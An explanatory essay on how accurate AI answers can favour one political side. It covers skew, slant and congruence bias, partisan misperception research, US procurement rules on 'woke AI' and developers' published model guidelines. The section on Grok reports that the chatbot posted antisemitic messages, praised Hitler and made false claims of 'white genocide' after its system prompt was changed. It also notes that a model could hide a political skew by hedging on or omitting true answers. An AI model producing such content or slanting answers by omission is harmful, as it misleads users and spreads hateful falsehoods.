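# When an AI model's factually correct answers favour one political side

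## What does it mean for correct answers to favour one side?

People ask AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude political questions, and many of these have factual answers, such as whether crime rose last year, whether immigrants commit more crime, or whether rent control makes housing scarce. Parties have a stake in the answers because most political positions rely on factual claims. Researchers, governments and the companies that build the models want to know whether a model's answers are politically biased, but they have not agreed on what that would mean. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released its own bias test, it acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. Part of the difficulty is that a model can answer every factual question correctly and still help one party more than the other.

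Suppose a quiz has ten politically charged claims, each either true or false. For each claim, one answer helps Party A and the other helps Party B. If the correct answer helps A on seven of the claims, someone who gets all ten right will have helped A seven times and B three times. That person looks like a supporter of A to an observer who only counts how often each party was helped.

Suppose someone else splits the verdicts five and five. To reduce A's total from seven to five, they must have wrongly decided at least two claims in B's favour. Each extra mistake for B needs a matching mistake for A to keep the split even, so a five–five record can contain two, four, six or eight wrong answers. A seven–three record doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because three mistakes in each direction would leave the score at seven to three with six of the ten answers wrong.

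### Skew and slant

Directional skew is the degree to which a set of answers helps one political side more than the other, whether or not the answers are true. Slant is a departure from the evidence that benefits one side, whether through error, uneven confidence, or uneven selection and wording. In the quiz, the perfect scorer's answers skew toward A without any slant. The person who split the verdicts evenly avoided skew only by slanting toward B.

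Correct answers can favour one side in real data as well. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started from 10,490 cause-and-effect findings in leading economics and finance journals. They picked out those where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. The published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, and that side was the pro-intervention one in 507 (57.7%). A model that got all 878 right would therefore agree with the pro-intervention side more often.

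The 20 language models tested leaned pro-intervention by about the right amount. Of the answers that matched either side's expectation, 59.5% matched the pro-intervention one. Anyone checking only the skew would have passed them. But the models were right 70.3% of the time when the published finding was pro-intervention and only 59.8% when it was pro-market. Seventeen of the 20 had a gap in that direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions, and were slightly more accurate on the pro-market findings.

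Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as ideological distortion, and it shrank only to 9.5 points when they compared findings of similar difficulty. They may be right, but a model with no political slant would also produce some gap. If a model is unsure of an answer and has learned from training that published results are more often pro-intervention, it is sensible to guess the more common result. That guess will be right on pro-intervention findings and wrong on pro-market ones. The gap is therefore evidence of slant, but weaker evidence than it first appears. It also varied by subject, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade, which fits poorly with a uniform bias toward government.

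### Questions of fact and questions of value

This applies only to empirical questions, such as whether crime rose, which evidence can in principle settle. Whether prison sentences should be longer is a question of values. Two people can agree on every crime figure and still disagree about it because they differ over what offenders deserve or how much liberty a given amount of safety is worth.

Users rarely separate factual questions from value judgements. Someone might ask a model, "Crime keeps going up, so shouldn't judges hand out longer sentences?" The claim that crime is rising can be checked against police data. The assumption that longer sentences reduce crime is also empirical, though harder to establish. Whether that reduction would justify the extra years in prison is a value judgement, which evidence alone can't settle. If a model replies only that crime has fallen, it corrects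 the factual premise, but a reader could easily mistake the correction for an argument against longer sentences, even though a person can consistently want longer sentences while crime is falling.

The answer to even a seemingly simple question, such as whether crime is falling, depends on the date and the type of crime. US homicides rose by nearly 30% in 2020, the largest one-year jump on record, and then fell by 18.1% in 2025, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). Violent crime as a whole has been declining since 2022. Why it declined is also an empirical question, but it hasn't been settled. President Trump claimed credit for his policies. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, pointed out that rates were falling in cities with very different policing strategies and political leadership, and warned against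 crediting any party before the evidence was available. The FBI's figures are enough to say confidently that violent crime fell, but not who caused the decline.

Partisans draw the line between fact and value to suit themselves. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found that as Americans' views grow more polarized, they increasingly see their own side as holding facts and the other side as holding opinions. Complaints that a model has presented opinion as fact therefore need checking against the claim the model made.

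### Calibration, discrimination and congruence bias

Counting right and wrong verdicts misses a good deal, because answers also carry degrees of confidence and errors have a direction.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. For example, if it gives 100 claims an 80% chance of being true, 80 of them should be true. But suppose 50 of those claims help the left, of which 35 are true, and the other 50 help the right, of which 45 are true. The model was then overconfident about the claims that help the left, since 70% were true, and underconfident about those that help the right, since 90% were true. This uneven confidence is a form of slant, and checking only the total of 80 would miss it.

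Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, which is not the same as a general readiness to say "true". Suppose two people each judge ten true claims and ten false ones. The first accepts all twenty, and so gets every true claim right but shows no discrimination. The second discriminates well, accepting nine of the true claims and only two of the false ones.

Congruence bias, which psychologists often call myside bias, is a greater readiness to accept claims that help one's own side, whether true or false. A language model has no party membership, so for a model the term has to mean a greater readiness to accept claims that help some particular side. Suppose a model accepts nine of ten true claims and five of ten false claims when they help the left, but only five of ten true claims and one of ten false claims when they help the right. It judges 14 of 20 claims correctly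 in each group, but it is still plainly biased, because it mostly errs by accepting false claims that help the left and rejecting true claims that help the right.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng, in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, separate these quantities with signal detection theory, a method that came out of research on perception. Let $H$ be the share of true claims a person accepts and $F$ the share of false claims. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.9)\approx 1.28$ and $z(0.1)\approx -1.28$. In the standard form of the theory, discrimination is

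$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

and the threshold for accepting a claim is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where a higher $c$ means more reluctance. In the example just given, $d'$ is 1.28 for both groups of claims. The threshold is −0.64 for claims that help the left and +0.64 for claims that help the right. Congruence bias is the difference between the two thresholds, here 1.28.

Each of these can change without the others. Gawronski and his co-authors describe a study in which American Democrats and Republicans distinguished true from false political information quite accurately but also showed strong myside bias. A model that does well on a test of factual knowledge could also have such a bias.

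### Why the answers marked correct may favour one side

Suppose an evaluator gives a model a quiz and finds that seven of the ten answers marked correct help Party A. The facts on those topics may favour A. The quiz writer may have chosen questions that suit A. The answer key, the source used to decide which answers are correct, may be slanted. Or the model may have selected and worded true statements in a way that helps A. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, so it is hard to tell from the score alone which ones apply.

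**The facts favour one side.** One party may be wrong more often than another, on a given topic or overall. Support for restricting immigration comes mainly from the right, and a common argument for it is that immigrants bring crime. In *Immigration and Crime*, Marie and Pinotti (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that it "overwhelmingly suggests" immigrants do not raise crime levels in the communities where they settle. They found the same in their own analysis of new international data. An accurate answer on this point is awkward for the right.

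The evidence on rent control is awkward for the left, which has been its main supporter. *Rent control effects through the lens of empirical research*, a review from the German economic institute DIW Berlin, covers 60 studies published between 1972 and 2022. Every study that looked at the quality of controlled housing found that it deteriorated. Rents for uncontrolled homes generally rose. The results on new construction were more mixed. A little over half of the studies found a decline, and several found no significant effect. Smart Cities Dive reported that in a later version of the review, 12 of 16 studies found that rent control reduced the overall supply of housing.

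**The choice of questions can favour one side.** In 2010 the economist Daniel Klein and the pollster Zeljka Buturovic published the results of an economics quiz in which progressives and liberals did much worse than conservatives and libertarians. Most of the eight questions they scored challenged positions held on the left, and none was clearly slanted against the right. *Economic Enlightenment Revisited* (Buturovic and Klein, 2011) reported a new survey with nine more questions, all of which challenged conservative or libertarian positions. The left's apparent disadvantage disappeared: every group did poorly, and each tended to do worst on the questions that challenged its own views. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Klein retracted his original conclusion and attributed the mistake to myside bias.

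The problem would remain even if both quizzes had flawless answer keys, because a quiz writer can make a perfect answerer look as left-wing or right-wing as they like through the choice of questions. No choice is obviously neutral, since nobody has a list of all political facts from which to draw a random sample. The 57.7% in the study by Lee and colleagues has the same limit. It reflects what economists chose to investigate and what leading journals chose to publish, which may differ from how often each side is right about the economy.

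**The answer key is slanted.** In the ten-claim quiz, the true score might be five to five, with two doubtful claims marked in A's favour. The 2010 economics quiz had similar problems. The Washington Examiner reported that its key counted it as unenlightened to agree that Third World workers at American companies overseas are being exploited. The economist Roderick Hill objected that the answer depends on an ethical judgement about what exploitation is. Hill (2010) also disputed the key on free trade, citing a simulation in which a multilateral tariff cut produced a net rise in US unemployment. Scoring a value question as a factual one always counts against the side whose values differ from those built into the key.

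Sometimes the evidence does not yet support any answer key. Cantoni and Pons (2021), in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, followed US voters from 2008 to 2018 and found that strict identification laws had no negative effect on turnout and no effect on fraud. That would count against both the Democrats' usual warning that such laws keep people from voting and the Republicans' defence of them as a protection against fraud. But other research, including work by the Government Accountability Office, has linked strict photo ID laws to lower turnout, and the debate continues, according to MIT Election Lab's *Voter identification*. Whether an answer key marked "these laws reduce turnout" true or false would depend on which studies it was built on, so the defensible answer is that researchers disagree.

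**True statements are selected and worded to help one side.** In the debate over rent control, each side can cite accurate evidence. The DIW review found that 14 of 18 studies showed lower rents in controlled homes, which is the policy's purpose. A tenants' group can quote that, a landlords' group can quote the decay of the buildings, and both would be accurate. The same is true of immigration. In the developed countries that Marie and Pinotti compared, immigrants were on average twice as likely as natives to be in prison. That is compatible with their finding that immigration does not raise local crime rates. For example, immigrants may be too small a share of the population to move the overall rate, or their offences may displace some that natives would have committed. A model that always gave the prison figure and never the finding on local crime would make no factual errors, but it would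 have a marked slant that a true–false quiz could not detect.

The pattern also depends on where and when someone asks. Immigrants are about three times as likely as natives to be in prison in Austria and Denmark, while in the United States they have been under-represented in prisons for decades. The correct answer to "Are immigrants more likely to be in prison?" is therefore yes in Denmark and no in the United States, and the two answers help opposite sides. Most research on political bias in AI models uses American questions and American parties, so a skew measured there may not appear in other countries.

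The same correct answer can favour different sides at different times. Violent crime fell in both 2024 and 2025. Saying so favoured the Democrats in 2024, when they held the White House, and the Republicans a year later, when they did. Public opinion also shifted with the presidency. The share of Republicans who believed crime was rising dropped by 36 points between 2024 and 2025, while Democrats became more likely to believe it, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025).

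## What do governments and developers ask of a model when the facts are one-sided?

The US government requires the language models it buys to be both truthful and politically neutral. A model can easily be both when the facts help neither party, but federal officials haven't directly said whether an accurate answer that helps one party counts as taking sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their own models that address this question more fully, although they leave the model to judge whether a factual question is settled.

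### The executive order on "woke AI"

The federal rules come from the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on July 23. It applies only to models that federal agencies buy. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the order describes the government as "hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace but obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. A company can therefore still sell a slanted chatbot to the public, but if it sells the same model to the government, it has a reason to train it to the government's standard.

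The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model has to put historical accuracy, objectivity and scientific inquiry first, and it has to admit that an answer is uncertain when the reliable information has gaps or conflicts. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

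Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether immigration raises crime in the places where immigrants settle. The research Marie and Pinotti reviewed mostly found that it doesn't. Under the first principle, the model should say so, with as much confidence as the evidence supports. Whether the second principle allows this depends on what "partisan judgment" means. If it means a value judgment, or a claim that a developer built into the model for political reasons, the principle allows the accurate answer, even if it is unwelcome on the right. If it means any claim that the parties dispute, the answer violates the principle.

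The first reading is much more natural, because under the second the two principles would contradict each other on a large share of the factual questions in politics. The words "manipulate" and "intentionally" also suggest that someone has tampered with the answer. So answers that favour one side probably don't violate the order unless they are deliberately slanted. But the order doesn't define a partisan judgment or specify which principle takes priority if they conflict.

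The word "intentionally" also leaves a gap in the ban on encoding partisan judgments. A model could learn from its training data to accept claims more readily when they help one side, even if no one at the company intended it. The truth-seeking principle would cover this bias, but only where it led to wrong or overconfident answers.

The order's principles apply equally to both sides, but its introduction singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies and says that in AI it includes suppressing or distorting factual information. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models". A vendor could reasonably guess that this administration will be quicker to punish an answer that annoys the right than one that annoys the left, even if both are correct.

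### How the budget office and the GSA applied the order

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. On December 11, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to write the two principles into new contracts for language models, and to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must also give their staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

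Most of the guidance is about paperwork. At a minimum, a vendor has to supply:

- its acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes training, known risks and test scores;
- instructions for users;
- a way for users to send feedback.

An agency can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example is testing pairs of prompts on political topics. This can show whether a model treats opposing requests alike, but not whether its factual answers are right.

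Some of the other optional disclosures are more relevant to one-sided facts. An agency can ask what instructions the model has for cases where reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation". It can also ask for separate scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions, which could expose a model that hedges on everything, because its answers to the straightforward questions would be too vague. But agencies don't have to request any of this, and the guidance has no answer key for political questions and no procedure for making one.

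So in practice, the agency decides whether a model is truthful, mostly from documents that the vendor wrote. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, objected soon after the order that companies would have to match each agency's definition of truth-seeking and neutrality, and predicted censorship. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, worried more about the vendors, who can evaluate their own models and choose benchmarks that favour them. Hickok called for independent evaluation, which the budget office had required in its earlier guidance on buying AI but didn't mention in this guidance.

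Both objections can be right, because an agency with political motives could reject an accurate model and an inattentive agency could accept a slanted one. Hickok also argues that language models have no way to determine whether something is factual. That goes too far, since a model can look up the FBI's crime figures and cite them, and Vought lists source citation among the features an agency can ask about. It is harder to decide which sources should count when they disagree.

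The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the budget office's wording in two ways. It named DEI as an example of an ideological dogma, and it dropped the exception for judgments that the user asked for or could readily see. Under a literal reading, a developer could have been at fault if its model wrote a partisan speech on request.

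The draft was also unusually clear that the government would decide whether a model passed. The government could run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" at any time, without having to reveal the questions or methods. A vendor whose model failed might have had to pay for its removal. If the GSA's answer key had listed a true statement as false, or a disputed one as settled, the vendor might never have found out which one.

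The GSA softened its March draft in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a new draft that drops the reference to DEI. A vendor would owe removal costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and the government would have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand its finding. Vendors could therefore contest a judgment about the facts, which the March draft had not made possible.

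Companies still objected to the revised GSA clause. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that the GSA received more than 75 comments, including complaints that "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. A coalition of contractors pointed out that many of its members only resell or host other companies' models, so they can't guarantee that those models are neutral.

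In the final version, the GSA removed most of the language about unbiased AI principles and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The replacement text, quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These requirements are close to the truth-seeking principle on its own. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

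The final clause is an improvement for questions with a clear answer, because it requires accuracy and does not fault a model whose accurate answers mostly help one party. But the government kept the right to test models for bias, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". It can also now suspend a model at any time, whereas under the June draft a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. An official who counted a skew in accurate answers as bias could still use these powers against the model.

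The neutrality principle also remains in the executive order and the budget office's guidance, so vendors may still find it in contracts with other agencies.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document describing the character and behaviour it wants the model to have. The document asks Claude to "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness" on politically sensitive topics. It also asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives, but only "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". If someone asks whether US violent crime fell in 2025, Claude should say that it did. If someone asks whether burglars deserve longer sentences, which is a question of values, Claude should lay out several views.

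The general rules on honesty support the same conclusion. Claude is supposed to be calibrated, so it should not sound less sure than it is just because an answer is politically awkward. Askell and colleagues call deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and treat them as violations of honesty. They also forbid creating a false impression through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Quoting only the prison figures on immigrants, as in the earlier example, would break this rule.

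Other parts of the constitution call for balance. Claude should "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions", and Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see it, rightly, as fair and trustworthy. The word "rightly" implies that people can be mistaken, for example when they think an accurate model is biased. But a model that errs toward balance whenever it is unsure will sometimes present two sides of a question that has one well-supported answer.

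An earlier Anthropic text is harder to reconcile with one-sided facts. In November 2025, as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", Anthropic published a post on its efforts to make Claude politically even-handed (Fortune, 2025). The post lists character traits that Anthropic rewards during training, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

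This is a sensible goal for tone and for questions of value, but it doesn't work as a rule about facts. The perfect scorer in the earlier quiz would have failed it. A model could satisfy the trait by hedging on or omitting some of the correct answers that help the favoured party, which Anthropic presumably doesn't want. Anthropic now calls the constitution the final authority on what it wants from Claude and aims to keep its other training consistent with that document, so the duty of accuracy should take precedence.

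Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice. Operators can't make Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A tenants' group could therefore presumably have Claude make a one-sided but true case for rent control, as long as users knew it was one-sided.

Claude mostly decides for itself whether an answer is clear. Askell and colleagues want its confidence to follow the evidence, even when a government agency or an official scientific body disagrees. They generally prefer cultivating good judgment to writing strict rules, and the political guidance doesn't list settled questions or specify whose consensus matters. On immigration and local crime, for example, most researchers agree but the public is divided. If a lack of public consensus were enough to require several perspectives,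 almost every politically charged fact would qualify, and the duty of accuracy would have little effect. Expert consensus is the more plausible reading, but then Claude has to decide who the experts are.

Trump has claimed credit for the fall in crime. A model that called the cause unsettled would be following both Anthropic's constitution and the GSA's clause, which requires models to acknowledge uncertainty. But an official at the agency buying the model might still mark the answer as biased if they accepted the president's account.

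### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models to "assume an objective point of view" by default. On topics with several perspectives, a model should fairly describe the significant ones, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each attention in proportion to its support. If a question mixes factual and subjective parts, the model should separate them as far as it can. It should also point out where details are disputed or still changing.

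OpenAI's wording comes closer than Anthropic's to what journalists call weight of evidence, which means giving each position space and confidence in proportion to its support. Under Anthropic's constitution, a model first decides whether there is a consensus and then whether to offer several views, while OpenAI's approach has it vary how much weight each view gets. On rent control, a model following OpenAI's approach would spend little time on the idea that controls don't harm housing quality, since the studies in the DIW review found that they do. It would spend more on whether controls reduce new construction, where the results are mixed.

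"Support" is ambiguous, because a view can have a lot of support among voters and very little in the evidence. OpenAI's emphasis on reliable sources suggests that "support" means evidence, at least for factual claims. But OpenAI doesn't list those sources, so the model has to judge which ones are reliable from what it learned in training. If that training led it to rate one side's sources too highly, its answers could be slanted even when it follows the rule.

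Google draws a similar line in its published overview of the Gemini app. It wants Gemini to offer multiple perspectives on political, religious and moral subjects that primary sources or expert consensus can't easily settle, which implies that Gemini should directly answer questions they can settle. Google at least names two authorities, but they don't always agree with each other, and experts sometimes disagree among themselves, as the research on voter identification laws showed.

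### Grok and the question about political violence

Elon Musk's company xAI makes a chatbot called Grok, which answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In June 2025 a user asked it whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok replied that the data suggested right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadlier, which matched most published counts of killings at the time. Musk called this a "major fail" and "objectively false", said Grok was repeating legacy media, and said he was working on it.

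A good objection, by the other developers' standards, would have identified an error. Musk could have argued that Grok's sources defined political violence badly, or that Grok should have sounded less certain about frequency than about deaths. In his reply, he instead rejected the conclusion and blamed the type of source.

xAI's instructions to Grok soon reflected the same distrust. In early July the company published a new version of Grok's system prompt, the standing text a model receives before a user's message. In it, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or statistics, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. The company also told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

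Taken literally, most of this is compatible with accuracy, since a well-substantiated claim is worth stating whether or not it is politically incorrect. But the instruction drew attention to claims that offend one side and not to claims that offend the other. A model following it could make only true claims and still be slanted in which ones it included.

On July 8, Grok went well beyond slant, posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. A few days later the company apologized and blamed a separate update that had reintroduced old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the update was active for 16 hours and also made Grok echo extremist posts by X users, so it is hard to tell how much the published line contributed.

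Later that year, the New York Times compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions, written by the polling organization NORC, under different versions of its instructions. *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025) reported that by July 11 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI systems, audited Grok that July and found it to the right of most rival models but still left of centre.

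Both audits are good evidence that a company can shift a model's politics quickly, and that the results can be messier than its owner intends. Neither shows whether Grok became more or less accurate, because both measured political direction. A move to the right could mean that xAI corrected a left-wing slant, introduced a right-wing one, or did both on different topics.

Grok was also a test of how seriously the government took its own principles. Hickok belongs to a coalition of civil society groups that told the budget office that buying Grok violated the executive order. Their examples included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust death toll. These are among the clearest empirical questions a model can be asked, so they should have been easy cases for the truth-seeking principle. Yet Hickok wrote that, as of March 2026, the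 administration had taken no action and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Defense Department platform open to more than 3 million people. xAI acknowledged political bias in its model card for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail on what it was doing about it, and the card for its successor, Grok 4.1, didn't contain the word "bias".

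## Do partisans differ in how often they are wrong about facts?

Several studies have found that American conservatives are, on average, worse than American liberals at telling true political news from false. This matters for AI models because an accurate model will more often contradict whichever side holds more misperceptions, meaning beliefs that conflict with the best available evidence. Conservatives aren't necessarily more biased, though. People can make more mistakes because more of the false claims they meet suit their side, even if they are no keener than anyone else to believe such claims.

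Early polls were poor evidence because of how pollsters chose their questions. Conservatives did badly on climate change, on whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and on where President Obama was born. But pollsters often picked topics like these because prominent Republicans had made misleading statements about them. The 2010 economics quiz had the same flaw, except that its choice of questions put liberals at a disadvantage.

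### A panel that judged viral news

For *Susceptibility of conservatives to political misperceptions*, Garrett and Bond (2021) took the 5,000 news stories with the most reactions, shares and comments on Facebook and Twitter every two weeks in the first half of 2019. From these they picked 20 political stories, ten with a clearly true main claim and ten with a clearly false one. They judged truth from the source, other news coverage, fact-checkers and academic experts, and summarized each claim in a short statement.

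A representative panel of 1,204 Americans then rated the 240 statements over 12 waves, using a four-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false" and without looking anything up. Between 801 and 908 people answered each later wave, and just under a third of the panel answered all 12.

A separate group of 45 online workers judged which side each statement helped. Five Democrats and five Republicans read each one and said how it would make them feel about each party's candidates and causes if it were true. Garrett and Bond coded a statement as favouring a party if Democrats and Republicans both thought that party came out ahead, or less damaged. They coded it as favouring neither if the two groups contradicted each other or both saw no advantage.

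The true and false statements turned out to favour opposite sides:

| Widely shared statements | Helped the left | Helped the right | Helped neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 65.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
| False | 23.3% | 45.8% | 30.9% |

Conservatives accepted more of the false statements than liberals did, and somewhat fewer of the true ones. Garrett and Bond measured how well people told true statements from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing at random and 1 is perfect. Strong conservatives' score was closer to 0.5 than to strong liberals' score. Strong conservatives were also more inclined to call statements true, regardless of which side the statements helped.

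Some of the differences were large. In one example from Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), 54% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans correctly said it was definitely true that federal investigators had found extreme overcrowding and serious health risks at migrant facilities in Texas. 41% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats said the same of a false statement that Hillary Clinton had colluded with Russia to sell it 20% of the US uranium supply in exchange for donations to the Clinton Foundation.

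### Why equal bias produces unequal accuracy

Suppose a liberal and a conservative judge claims in the same way. Each accepts 80% of true claims that help their own side, 70% of those that help neither side and 60% of those that help the other side. For false claims, the figures are 40%, 30% and 20%. The two are equally biased and equally good at spotting falsehoods.

Of the panel's 120 true statements, about 78 helped the left and 12 helped the right. Of the 120 false ones, about 28 helped the left and 55 helped the right. If the liberal and the conservative both judged all 240, the liberal would get about 177 right (74%) and the conservative about 159 (66%). Most of the claims that suit liberals are true and most that suit conservatives are false, so the liberal's bias mostly pushes toward the right answer and the conservative's toward the wrong one. If the statements had leaned the other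 way, the two scores would have swapped.

Garrett and Bond found this effect in their participants. Their model predicted that the average participant would have a discrimination score of 0.63 if 10% of the true statements in a wave helped the participant's party, and 0.77 if 90% did. But when the share of false statements that helped the party rose from 10% to 90%, the predicted score fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

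"Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions" describes the mix of claims as a partial explanation for the accuracy gap between liberals and conservatives in its abstract, and later says the mix largely explains the gap, but it gives no percentage. Of the true statements, 65% helped Democrats and 10% helped Republicans. By a rough calculation from the paper's estimates, that difference alone would account for about 0.10 on the discrimination scale, which is a lot when guessing and perfection are only 0.5 apart. But ideology still clearly predicted accuracy after the analysis accounted for the mix of claims, so the mix probably isn't the full explanation. Garrett, who co-wrote the paper, said the data couldn't explain the remainder.

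The gap between liberals and conservatives changed from wave to wave. According to Ohio State University, the two groups did equally well when most of the true stories were politically neutral. When more of the true stories were political, liberals improved and conservatives' scores didn't change. Liberals also improved when more of the true statements hurt their side, so their gains didn't come only from truths that favoured them. But their scores fell faster than conservatives' when more of the falsehoods favoured liberals, and in the most extreme cases they did about as badly as conservatives.

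It's unclear why the viral claims were so lopsided. Garrett and Bond suspect foreign propaganda and the falsehoods of Donald Trump, who was president at the time. They leave open how much depends on which party is in power. They note that a liberal slant in the news media could explain why the popular truths helped the left, but not why the popular falsehoods helped the right. (A liberal slant among the people deciding what was false could explain both.) Conservative outlets may also publish misleading stories because their audience wants them. In that case the supply of falsehoods results partly from bias, and treating it as a separate cause would understate conservatives' bias.

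### A sample from the wider news supply

Viral stories are an unrepresentative sample of political news. In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) tried to represent the whole supply, including stories that few people shared. He collected 775,282 items from US sources on Google News between October 2019 and May 2020, and 710 items that Snopes, PolitiFact or Truth or Fiction had rated completely true or completely false. He then drew 40 items at random from each collection, replacing any that were opinion pieces or not about politics. All 40 Google News items were true, and 31 of the 40 fact-checked items were false.

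In June 2020, 1,393 Americans each read eight items from a set of true and false ones and rated their accuracy from 0 to 6. The study estimated that extremely liberal participants rated true items 1.13 points higher than false ones, and that extremely conservative participants rated them 0.6 points higher. As in the 2019 panel, the false items favoured conservatives more often than the true ones did.

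But Clemm von Hohenberg also found that the liberals in the study, though better at telling true from false, had the larger congruence bias. They gave noticeably more credit to items that fitted their politics, while the most conservative participants gave such items no extra credit.

Both differences tended to disappear when he reanalysed subsets of the items in which the two sides had equal numbers of favourable false items and equal numbers of favourable true items. This supports Garrett and Bond's view that the mix of claims matters a great deal.

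His sample isn't representative of the news either. Because half of the items came from fact-checkers, almost two in five were false, which is surely far more than most people see in a normal week. The sample also depends on what those fact-checkers chose to check.

Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed an influential earlier experiment in which Clinton supporters had judged 24 Facebook headlines more accurately than Trump supporters. He repeatedly drew 16 of the headlines at random, keeping the balance of true and false and of left and right. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of the draws. With a slightly different set of headlines, the original researchers might well have reported no difference between the parties.

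People also choose their news, so he simulated what would happen if everyone mostly saw items that suited them. The liberals' advantage shrank a little because they now saw more falsehoods they were inclined to believe. Conservatives still saw more false items, 25 on average compared with about 14 for liberals.

### Does the ability gap survive a balanced test?

If the mix of claims were the only cause, liberals and conservatives should do equally well on a balanced quiz. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 16 headlines. Eight suited Democrats and eight suited Republicans, and half of each set were true. Liberals judged 10.93 of the 16 correctly on average and conservatives 9.26, a gap that the mix of claims can't explain.

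Rathje and colleagues' result conflicts with Clemm von Hohenberg's result on balanced subsets, and neither is decisive. Rathje and colleagues chose only 16 headlines, on which Democrats and Republicans had disagreed strongly in an earlier test. Clemm von Hohenberg chose 80 items at random, but each participant saw only eight. Conservatives are probably somewhat worse at telling true items from false ones even when the items are balanced, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which items the researchers use.

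Clemm von Hohenberg gave participants a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. Scores did not correlate with ideology, so the gap in "ability" shouldn't be read as a gap in intelligence. Conservatives trusted the media less and scored slightly lower on digital literacy, but neither difference accounted for the gap. It may come from what people already know, since someone who regularly reads accurate coverage of a topic will find a false headline about it easier to spot.

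### Which side is more biased?

In a survey of 951 visitors to a psychology website, reported in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018), Democrats rated the average Republican as much more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans said the reverse.

Accuracy scores can't settle this because they reflect both bias and knowledge. Psychologists instead give people identical information and change only which side it helps. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated invented studies of whether executions deter murder. The studies' methods were the same, but their results differed. On average, participants thought a study was better designed when its result supported their view. In another experiment, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy more when they believed their own party supported it.

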